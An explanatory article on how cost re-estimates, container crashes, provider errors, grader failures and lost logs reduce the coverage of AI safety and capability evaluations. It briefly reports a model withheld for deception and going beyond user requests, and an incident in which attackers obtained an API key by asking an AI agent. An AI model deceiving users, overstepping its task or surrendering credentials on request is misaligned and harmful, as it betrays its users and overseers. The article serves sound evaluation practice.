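# How budget overruns and infrastructure failures shrink planned AI safety evaluations

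## What is the gap between a planned evaluation and a completed one?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, or might do harm by itself. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and some governments and independent groups run their own. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how to measure the risk of biological weapons, for example. An evaluator can score a model's answers to a set of biology questions, or check whether people who use the model need less time to plan a misuse.

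Evaluators normally decide in advance how much testing to do, but they do not always complete it. Testing can cost more than expected, computers can crash, and files can disappear, so the published score is based on less testing than planned. Attrition is the general name for planned testing that never reaches the published result.

### The parts of an evaluation

The basic unit of an evaluation is a task, meaning one problem or scenario with a rule for deciding whether the model succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from the large developers, often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find a flag hidden in a computer system. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (published before February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute) notes that software can score these challenges automatically, because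 the model either captures the flag or doesn't.

An attempt is one try by a model at one task. A model that solves a task once may fail it the next time, so evaluators usually collect several attempts per task. The number of attempts also limits what they can measure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which calls an attempt a "trial", describes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. This measure is useful for assessing an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt at a task succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in ten attempts and about 34% in four.

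The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the outcome. The scorer may be a simple program, a second AI model using a written rubric, or a human expert. A run is one launch of the whole evaluation on one model in one setting. Settings differ in, for example, which tools the model has and whether its safeguards are on.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, while propensity evaluations test how often it chooses to do something, such as deceiving a user. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, calls this the most fundamental distinction in AI evaluation, and it affects how much losing attempts weakens the results. One clear success can be enough to show that a model has an ability. *The case for evaluating model behaviors* describes propensity evaluations as addressing "how often" questions,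 and estimating a frequency takes many attempts, especially when the frequency is low. Suppose a model has an independent 1-in-200 chance of deceiving the user on each attempt. An evaluation with 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of observing the deception at least once, compared with 83% for an evaluation with 350 attempts.

### How a result reaches a release decision

Developers connect evaluations to decisions through thresholds, which are scores or findings that a developer has said will trigger stronger safeguards or a delay. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one version of this procedure. Before deploying a model, the company runs a suite of evaluations for which it has set certain performance levels in advance. A model that reaches one of these levels may have crossed into a higher tier of risk. The company then weighs other evidence, including attempts by outside experts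 to elicit harmful behaviour, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

Under this procedure, OpenAI treats the ability a model shows in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what it can do. It also reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. Both practices offer some protection when an evaluation is incomplete, but only if the people making the judgment know that it is incomplete.

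Capability and propensity findings can both hold up a model's release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have capabilities that meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Six weeks later, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the reasons it gave were propensities: high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what the user had asked for.

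### One evaluation from plan to result

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know how well a new model finds flaws in software. Its evaluators plan 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks, for a total of 1,000 attempts. The developer has said that it will add safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts.

Shortly before launch, the team recalculates the cost and finds that each attempt will be more expensive than it had assumed. It keeps all 100 tasks but cuts the attempts to 4 per task, or 400 in total. During the run, 28 attempts crash and 372 finish. The files for 22 of the finished attempts are missing or unreadable, so nobody can score them, which leaves 350 usable attempts.

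| Stage | Attempts | Share of planned | Share of launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 1,000 | 100% | – |
| Launched after the cost re-estimate | 400 | 40% | 100% |
| Finished | 372 | 37.2% | 93% |
| Usable | 350 | 35% | 87.5% |

Coverage is the number of usable attempts divided by the number of planned attempts, here 350/1,000, or 35%. A report could also correctly state that 87.5% of attempts yielded a usable result, by dividing by the 400 attempts that were launched. That figure leaves out 600 of the 650 missing attempts, because they were dropped before the launch. A reader who sees only the 87.5% will imagine a run with some technical trouble, when the evaluation shrank by almost two thirds.

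The software may supply that denominator without anyone choosing it. AISI publishes an open-source evaluation harness called Inspect. Its log reference page, *inspect_ai.log*, defines the planned count for a run as the number of selected tasks multiplied by the number of repeats. For the invented evaluation, the log would show a total of 400. The log has fields for the size of the task set and any limit on how much of it to run, so it can show a cut in tasks, but it doesn't show a cut from ten repeats to four because it records only the four.

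Some researchers do define a ratio of this kind formally. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026), a capability study, uses an availability rate:

availability rate = 100 × N(scored) / N(expected)

<br>

The figure that *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* produces in this way depends on when someone writes down the expected number of attempts. This could be done when AISI documents, reviews and approves its experiments, which it does before starting work on the model and likens to preregistration in science. AISI's list of what goes into the plan includes tasks, scoring and analysis, but doesn't mention the number of attempts. Adding that number would fix the denominator at 1,000 before a budget overrun or crash could change it.

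The count of completed items can also mislead. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examined the files from a capability benchmark in which AI models wrote reports on medical scans. The plan called for 300 report files. One was missing and two were empty, which left 297. The log had marked the two empty files "ok", so a count based on the log would have been 299. The difference is tiny here, and the audit is useful mainly as an example of how the number of finished files can differ from the number of usable ones.

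### What causes the loss, and what goes missing

The invented evaluation lost attempts to all three main causes: 600 to a cost re-estimate, 28 to crashes and 22 to lost files. Cutting attempts after a cost re-estimate is a decision that people usually make before they have seen results. A crash is an infrastructure error, a failure of the machines, network, model service or harness rather than a failure by the model at its task. Lost files can destroy work that the model had already completed. AISI's *Handling Errors*, a guide for users of Inspect, explains that if the program dies suddenly, the log will be missing any finished attempts not yet written to disk.

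Attempts are the smallest unit an evaluation can lose, but it can also lose whole tasks. The team could have reached the same 400 attempts by keeping ten per task and dropping 60 tasks. Coverage at launch would still be 40%, but the evaluation would provide no evidence about the kinds of software flaw that appeared only in those 60 tasks.

A team can also drop one version of a model from its tests. AISI asks developers for both the version they plan to release and one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because the second better shows what the model can do. If evaluators run out of time and test only the release version, every attempt in that run may be intact, and coverage would look perfect unless the count included the attempts planned for the other version. When a team abandons a whole evaluation, there may be no score or log that would lead anyone to ask about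 it.

### Smaller evaluations that have lost nothing

Many evaluations are small by design. Anthropic recommends that teams in the early stages of building an AI agent start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to a system tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. AISI tests in tiers, from automated checks that take a few days to expert work that can take several weeks, and moves up a tier when the quicker tests find something worrying. An evaluation of 30 tasks that runs as planned has 100% coverage. It may still be too small for the decision at hand, but that is a design flaw that readers can judge from the published numbers.

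Removing a faulty task is also different from losing a good one. Anthropic describes a model that initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a capability benchmark. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were unclear, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%. Keeping such faulty tasks would preserve the sample size but make the results unreliable. However, a team that removes tasks after seeing the scores can also remove inconvenient ones, so removed tasks should be counted separately, with the reasons stated.

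*HarnessSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, separates unsupported cases from infrastructure failures. If the agent software cannot support a case, the benchmark counts this as a limit on coverage, which it reports out of 328 cases. It excludes attempts spoiled by broken infrastructure from the results, and its rules forbid recording them at the lowest stage on its scale instead.

Some tests were never planned. OpenAI's framework lists harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence operations, among its serious risks, but the company argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than evaluation beforehand. One can disagree with that choice, but it is a gap in the plan rather than a failure to complete a planned test.

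### When a loss is quiet

A loss is quiet when a report gives the final number without the planned one. In the invented evaluation, "We scored 350 attempts" is true, but it gives a reader no reason to suspect that 1,000 were planned. The omission need not be intended to deceive. Evaluators may have forgotten the old plan, or may never have thought of it as part of the result. Shared practices are also new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency, observed in 2026 that consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

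A paper can account for its unfinished tests in very little space. *After the Fix* (2026), a study of how AI agents reuse corrected experience, has a table with separate columns for completed attempts, attempts that ran out of budget, errors and the total. Its rows add up to 2,200 attempts, of which 2,147 were completed, 51 ran out of budget and 2 hit errors. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of how reliable language models are as observers, lists the test windows that its researchers aborted or voided and excludes them from every denominator. The aborted windows used up money and time, but the study's four main batteries of tests still finished in full, with 1,000, 4,000, 340 and 2,500 attempts.

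The size of a loss also doesn't determine how much it matters. The cut from 1,000 attempts to 400 in the invented evaluation is large, but the team made it before seeing any results and spread it evenly over the tasks. It makes the average success rate less precise but doesn't bias it, and a reader who knows about the cut can allow for that. The loss of 22 files is much smaller, but it could change the result. Suppose the model succeeded in 68 of the 350 usable attempts, or 19.4%, just under the developer's threshold of 20%. If 7 of the 22 lost attempts were also successes, the true count was 75 out of 372, or 20.2%, and the model should have triggered the additional safeguards.

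## Why do evaluations cost more than planned, and what gets cut?

The largest loss in the invented evaluation came from a cost re-estimate. This formula gives the approximate cost of an evaluation:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × settings × (tokens × price + machine time + grading) + retries + human baselines

Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes, and model providers usually charge for them by the million. Machine time is time on the computers where the model works. Retries replace attempts that crashed or proved invalid. A human baseline is a set of attempts by people at the same tasks, so that evaluators can compare their scores with the model's.

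*PaperBench* (2025), a capability benchmark in which an AI agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, shows how evaluation costs add up. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), a survey of evaluation costs, puts the token cost at about $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1 model. Each attempt also uses a graphics processor for 12 hours, which costs $18 at the survey's rate of $1.50 an hour, and grading costs another $66. The total is $484 per paper and $9,680 for all 20, close to the survey's rounded figure of $9,500.

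The $66 pays for a second model, o3-mini, to check the agent's work against each item of a long rubric. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the benchmark, by the survey's estimate. That would be twice the cost of the agent's tokens.

Other evaluations have different major expenses. In MLE-bench, a capability benchmark from OpenAI, an agent enters 75 data-science competitions and has 24 hours for each. By the survey's figures, one pass costs roughly $5,500, including $2,700 for processors. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier models, built RE-Bench to test whether agents can do AI research. The processors for one pass cost only $140 to $840, but the human baseline consists of 71 attempts by experts, at up to eight hours each. If an expert's time cost $100 an hour, the baseline would cost up to $56,800. However, METR pays for the baseline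 only once and can reuse it for every later model.

### Why the token count is hard to predict

Evaluators choose the number of tasks, attempts and settings, and they can get a quote for machine time, but they can't control how much a model will read and write before it finishes a task or gives up. If they plan before the final model exists, they have to guess that amount from an older model or an unfinished version of the new one.

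That guess can be badly wrong even for two models from the same company. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a capability benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and its Opus 5 used 6.5 billion on the same tasks. A team that had planned its Sonnet 5 run from the Opus 5 figure would have needed 3.3 times as many tokens as it expected. The gap in dollars could be smaller or larger, depending on each model's token prices. Sonnet 5's run times also varied widely, and some attempts hit the benchmark's eight-hour limit.

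The harness affects the token count too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the costs of running seven models in three coding-agent harnesses on identical tasks. On 45 hard programming tasks, the harness changed the cost of Claude Opus 5.5 by only 8%. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in one run and 4.0 times as much in a repeat, with no detectable improvement in results. The model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts with the expensive harness, Claude Code, and 36 of 90 with the cheap one, OpenCode.

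Much of the difference arises because an agent works in steps, and at each step the harness resends its instructions and the conversation so far to the model. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent. The minimal harness is cheaper for some models, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in it and 104 in Claude Code. Because the conversation grew with every step, the minimal harness used the most tokens of the three harnesses. It is therefore hard to predict which harness will be cheapest for a new model without trying them.

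A trial run helps, but it may not predict the final cost either. Liu and Han ran a model called HY4-Preview through OpenCode twice on the same tasks, without changing anything. The average attempt cost 2.41 yuan the first time and 1.63 yuan the second, about a third less.

Some studies report much larger spreads. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites Exgentic, a $22,000 project that found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. Liu and Han cite a study in which, on a single task, one model used 139 times as many tokens in its worst harness as in its best. A factor of three or four is a more realistic allowance for a team choosing among well-made harnesses, though that estimate comes from one set of programming tasks.

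### What published evaluations have cost

The best public accounts of evaluation costs come from capability benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or about $1.84 for each of 21,730 attempts. Costs varied widely by benchmark, from an average of $13 per evaluation on the cheapest to over $450 on the most expensive.

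The table gives the April 2026 survey's figures for testing one model or agent once, except in the last two rows.

| Evaluation | What it covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 research problems, processors only | $140–$840 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web-browsing tasks | $5–$1,610 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| PaperBench, code only | 20 papers, without running the code | $4,200 |
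| MLE-bench | 75 data-science competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard, repeated eight times | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | $320,000 |

The $320,000 is a projection for a version nobody has paid for. It multiplies the $40,000 by eight, the number of repeats the survey considers statistically credible. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (*HAL*) site now lists 26,597 attempts. The team has paused adding new models and, according to the survey, did so to work on reliability.

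Some of the leaderboard's listed costs are too high. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed them from the leaderboard's logs and found that its software had counted some model calls twice. In 70 of 134 runs, the count was exactly double. One run listed at $149.98 had actually cost $74.99. The maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but as of early November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs. If the $40,000 total comes from the same records, the true total could be as low as $20,000, and the projection for eight repeats would fall too.

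Overestimating the price can also shrink an evaluation. If the leaderboard lists double the real price, a team that uses that figure to budget will plan half the attempts it could afford.

Evaluations can also go over budget when teams discard runs they have already paid for. Kapoor and colleagues had finished a costly set of runs on a customer-service benchmark when they found that one harness contained actual benchmark problems among its examples, so they removed that harness's results. Benchmark updates can also force teams to discard finished runs. Terminal-Bench changed its tasks and computing resources in version 4.0, and its maintainers tell users that such changes require new attempts. A team halfway through testing a set of models would have to start again or publish scores from two versions.

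Few dollar figures are available for safety evaluations themselves. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the total for thorough and timely testing of new AI capabilities at perhaps millions of dollars per year. It also says that running a model with a given ability soon gets much cheaper. An evaluator who waits for the price to fall can test the ability for less, but by then many more people can afford to use it.

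Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* gives a more specific example from July 2026. A client had asked EquiStamp, a company that runs evaluations for others, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the responsible way to do this was to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments also bid. Twenty tasks would then cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted them. The formula above leaves out this cost because it applies only to tasks that already exist.

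Outside evaluators don't always pay for their own tokens. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens for its evaluations. This removes what is often the largest expense, but it also lets the developer influence how much its own model is tested.

### The o3-preview re-estimate

Prices can also change after a run has finished. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation maintains ARC-AGI, a capability benchmark of visual puzzles that people find easy. Its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* announced a $10,000 cost limit for entries. In December 2024, the foundation tested o3-preview, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, on 100 puzzles withheld from the public.

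ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on these puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing power. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle.

Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the foundation's explanation that it couldn't yet give a cost for the large run because OpenAI had not settled its pricing. The small run cost an estimated $20 or so per puzzle. Multiplying this by 172 gives $3,440 per puzzle, and news reports later put the foundation's original estimate for the large run at $3,000 to $3,400.

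In March 2025, the foundation raised its estimate about tenfold, to roughly $30,000 per puzzle, because it now assumed that o3-preview would cost as much as o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model. Mike Knoop, one of the foundation's founders, considered o1-pro "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of computing involved, but he stressed that it was still a stand-in (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*).

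Around the same time, the 87.5% result disappeared from the leaderboard. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* quotes the chart's note: "Only systems which required less than $10,000 to run are shown." The large o3 run was listed there as missing.

The result was already over the limit before the price changed. ARC Prize's testing policy applies the $10,000 cap to a whole run, and at the old price of $3,000 per puzzle, 100 puzzles cost $300,000, thirty times the limit. In December, the foundation had also treated only the small run as eligible for the leaderboard. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, inferred that the new price "presumably" pushed the result over the limit, but took the limit to be $10,000 per puzzle (Ord, 2025).

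The per-run rule doesn't explain everything either. Ord notes that the re-estimate raised the small run from $20 to $200 per puzzle. At that rate, 100 puzzles cost $20,000, which is over the limit, yet the small run stayed on the chart. The re-estimate may well have prompted the foundation to clean up its leaderboard, but the large run was over the written rule's limit from the beginning.

The price came down again in December 2025, when ARC Prize recalculated it using the rate for a later model, o3-pro, of $80 per million tokens. The large run is now priced at $4,560 per puzzle, or $456,000 in total. It will probably never have an official price because, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

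The large run was complete: it covered all 100 puzzles, the foundation verified the score, and the announcement still reports it. The result was removed only from the leaderboard, where readers compare models. The same uncertainty would have done more harm before the launch, because a team with a fixed budget that planned at the March 2025 price would have bought about 15% of the testing it could afford at the December 2025 price.

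### Three ways to spend $10,000

The invented evaluation has a budget of $10,000 for 1,000 planned attempts. The team expected each attempt to use 1.5 million tokens at $4 per million, which is $6. Machine time and grading would add $2 each, bringing an attempt to $10 and using the whole budget. But the final model uses 5.25 million tokens per attempt, which cost $21. Even if machine time and grading stay the same, each attempt now costs $25. The full plan would cost $25,000, so the team can afford only 400 attempts.

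Instead of cutting tasks or attempts per task, it could keep all 1,000 attempts and set a smaller token budget for each. To get back to $10 per attempt, it would have to stop the model at 1.5 million tokens, less than a third of what the model uses on average.

| Cut | Coverage | What it still measures | What it stops measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks × 10 attempts | 40% | How reliably the model solves each remaining task | Everything about the other 60 tasks |
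| 100 tasks × 4 attempts | 40% | Average success over the full range of tasks | How reliably the model solves any one task |
| 100 tasks × 10 attempts, smaller token budget | 100% | What the model can do quickly | What it can do when it works for longer |

Suppose the team wants to know which kinds of software flaw the model can find at all, and the model solves every task 10% of the time, as in the earlier pass@k example. Under the original plan of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, we would expect at least one success on 65 tasks. Cutting to 40 tasks lowers that to 26, while keeping all 100 tasks but cutting to four attempts each lowers it to 34. Keeping all the tasks therefore shows more of what the model can do, but it also leaves 66 tasks that the model appears unable to solve, although it could solve every one of them. Dropping 60 tasks leaves only 14 such false failures, and it is clear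 that nobody tested the other 60.

Repeated runs also show how much of a score is luck. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a capability study, ran the same agent configurations several times on scientific tasks. Among genuine attempts at three of the tasks, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variation in scores, and the remaining 53.9% was variation between repeated runs of the same configuration. A team that runs each task once can't separate these two sources. ARC Prize openly accepts this limitation in its policy, which is to use a single run, with no averaging, and to spend no more than $10,000 on it.

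A team that chooses carefully which tasks to drop can shrink older benchmarks, where a model simply answers questions, far more than agent benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a project that cut one older test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The best method it describes for agent benchmarks keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which reduces the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still ranks the agents in nearly the same order.

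This method is a poor choice for a safety threshold, even though the size of the cut, from 100 tasks to 40 (a factor of 2.5), seems to suit it. A correct ranking of several models doesn't show whether this one reaches the 20% threshold. The method also drops the tasks that earlier models rarely solved, where a new and dangerous ability would be most likely to appear. A random choice of 40 tasks, spread over the different kinds of flaw, would be safer.

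The smaller token budget is the easiest cut to overlook, because coverage stays at 100%. But the evaluation now measures only what the model can do with 1.5 million tokens, and a real attacker could let it run longer. How much the limit lowers the score depends on the tasks, and readers can't begin to judge the effect unless the report states the token budget.

Some cuts change the task itself. The code-only version of *PaperBench* has the agent write the code for reproducing a paper but doesn't run it. This lowers the cost of grading from $66 to about $10 per paper and, according to the survey, halves the cost of the attempts. A good score shows that the agent can write plausible research code, but not whether the code produces the paper's results.

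Evaluators can also drop a model from part of their plan. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as they spent on everything else. They disclosed the gap and tested a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4, instead. In a safety evaluation, such a substitution could defeat the purpose of the test, because the most expensive model is often also the most capable, and a weaker model's result can't rule out a danger in the stronger one.

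## How do crashes, rate limits and lost checkpoints remove results?

Technical failures can stop an attempt from producing a result even when the budget covers it. In the invented evaluation, they removed 50 of the 400 attempts the team had paid for. An agent's attempt depends on a container (an isolated computing environment where it runs commands), a connection to the company that serves the model, a grader, and storage for the record. Any of these can fail while the others keep working. How much the evaluators can recover depends mainly on what they had saved before the failure and whether they can still use the same model.

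### When a container runs out of memory

Container management software guarantees each container a certain amount of memory and kills the container if it reaches a set limit. If the limit equals the guaranteed amount, a brief spike in memory use ends the attempt. The agent loses its running programs and any files the harness hasn't copied elsewhere. Evaluators can restart the attempt, but they pay for the tokens again, and an agent that takes the same approach may hit the same limit.

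Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that container errors caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability, and Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed containers that exceeded it, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

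To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark in six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step. Anthropic gives figures for three of the settings:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
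| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The score did not rise simply because crashed attempts turned into successes, even though errors fell by 5.3 points and the score rose by 6 between the first and last rows. Between strict limits and three times the recommended amount, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in score was no larger than chance could explain (p = 0.40). Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt rescued from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of that rise.

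The rest came from agents doing things that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. One Terminal-Bench task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python data science tools. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Tight limits therefore favour economical agents over those that make good use of a large machine, and generous limits do the reverse.

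Removing the memory limit prevents nearly all crashes but also changes what the evaluation measures. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount of memory and the kill limit separately, and keeping them close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition. A tight memory limit, like a small token budget, can also make a safety evaluation understate what a real attacker could do, since an attacker could rent a bigger machine.

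The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a capability benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. One would expect a smaller effect because these tasks need less memory. Other Anthropic models showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench to varying degrees, but the company has not rigorously tested models from other developers. At the 5.8% error rate, the invented evaluation would lose 23 of its 400 launched attempts, slightly fewer than the 28 crashes in the example.

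Containers can also cause problems while they are still running. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's capability benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had encountered at least one barrier in its environment, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or missing software.

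The 40% figure covers only failed tasks, not all attempts, and a barrier that appears in a failed attempt didn't necessarily cause the failure. On two of the three benchmarks, nearly every attempt included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. The 40% is the share of failures worth checking before attributing them to the model.

### When the provider refuses a request or cuts off an answer

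Most outside evaluators reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's computers. Providers set rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given period, and refuse requests above the cap. A refused request does little harm if the harness waits and sends it again. But an agent may make more than a hundred requests in one attempt. If one of them ultimately fails, the attempt ends, and the earlier work is lost unless the harness has saved it.

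Timeouts are harder to set correctly. A model may reason for many minutes before it sends anything, which looks the same as a dead connection. AISI's harness, Inspect, has an option to abandon a streamed response after a chosen period of silence and try again, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*. If that period is too short, it will cut off responses that are still in progress, and if it is too long, a dead connection can hold up the run. Retrying can produce a new answer, but it doesn't recover the interrupted reasoning. ARC Prize also ran into timeouts when it tested o3.

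A cut-off answer may produce no error. The provider stops the model early, the harness passes the unfinished text to the grader, and the grader marks it wrong. The rest of the answer was never generated, so someone has to notice that it is missing and run a new attempt.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, measured how much these problems vary between providers. It ran several open models, which anyone can host, on GPQA-Diamond, a capability benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. For each model, it changed only the provider and averaged the scores from four runs. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times, then counted any that still failed as wrong answers.

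Epoch AI found that scores differed between providers for every model it tested. Several providers refused requests for the model GLM-4.6 because of rate limits, which substantially lowered their scores. Others returned empty or unfinished answers that had not reached the token limit, and three providers enforced lower token limits than they advertised. A few answers hit a ten-minute timeout. The open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on this benchmark, so Epoch AI dropped the providers whose limits were too low.

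Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that this is common after a release and that the bugs get fixed over time. This is awkward for evaluators, who want to test a model when it is new.

Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers only because it was testing the providers. Its policy is to clear all errors before publishing benchmark scores, except in what it calls pathological cases. Other evaluators may not do this, and their software may not show them that errors occurred. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 popular projects for training and evaluating models and found that none reports the number of failed or skipped attempts next to the score. The audit has 51 entries because one project handles failures in two ways. In 11 entries the software counts serious failures as part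 of the score, in 31 it drops them with no visible count, and in 9 it logs them somewhere else. These figures describe software, so they don't show how many attempts real evaluations lost.

Frequent errors can also hide a more serious problem. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR and used roughly $600,000 of credits over about three weeks. A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app with a flaw that silently disabled its login check, and the attackers got the key by asking an agent for it. METR (2026) said its staff had not noticed the theft partly because they were used to "getting lots of weird rate limit and API errors", especially in large evaluations of unreleased models. Many of these errors were spurious and didn't reflect high usage.

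METR's two other reasons were that its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the data on refused requests, and that the developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to limit the spending. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. METR does not report losing any evaluation results to the theft, but the case shows that an important error can be hard to recognise among hundreds of harmless ones.

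### When the grader fails

A grader can fail after the model has finished its work. If the evaluators kept the transcript, which records what the model wrote and did, they can often regrade the attempt without running the model again.

Liu found that many attempts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard never received a grade. In TAU-bench Airline, a capability benchmark, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer, and the grader runs only when the conversation formally ends. The leaderboard's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and exited without triggering that ending, so the software recorded the attempt as a failure without grading it. Only 51% of this agent's attempts received a grade, compared with 98% for an agent designed for the benchmark.

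Liu graded the missing attempts from the saved logs, without calling any model. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, this raised the general-purpose agent's success rate from 30% to 43%. The leaderboard had shown it 13 points behind the specialised agent, but after the regrading the two were tied.

Most of this gain came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. The benchmark passes any attempt at those tasks that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing, so that part of the gain is weak evidence of ability. On tasks that require a change to the database, success rose from 28% to 33%. The 23 additional successes on those tasks are better evidence, because the agent made the required change in each of them.

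Regrading can produce wrong scores too. Liu also regraded saved attempts from τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, with a newer version of its grading software. The software misread the type of four telecom files and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. It printed warnings but kept running, and the scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points. The saved attempts were undamaged, so correct software could recover the scores.

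### When nobody saved the work

How much work survives a crash depends on how often the harness saves it. AISI explains in its guide to errors in Inspect that the program shuts down normally after an ordinary error, such as a failed API call. Its log keeps every finished attempt, so evaluators can rerun only the failed ones. If the whole program crashes, for example in a power failure, finished attempts missing from the log may still be recoverable from a separate database on disk, which Inspect keeps for three days after the program stops.

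Running many attempts at once speeds up an evaluation but can increase the number of results lost if it is interrupted. UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, a guide to running several evaluations together, explains that Inspect writes finished attempts to the log less often when more run at once. A team running 100 at once may be able to recover very few from an interrupted log. Inspect retries failed evaluations up to ten times by default, and a team can restart an interrupted set hours later without repeating finished work. But Inspect matches old attempts to tasks by their identifiers, so it can't safely reuse those attempts if someone has shuffled the tasks without giving them fixed identifiers.

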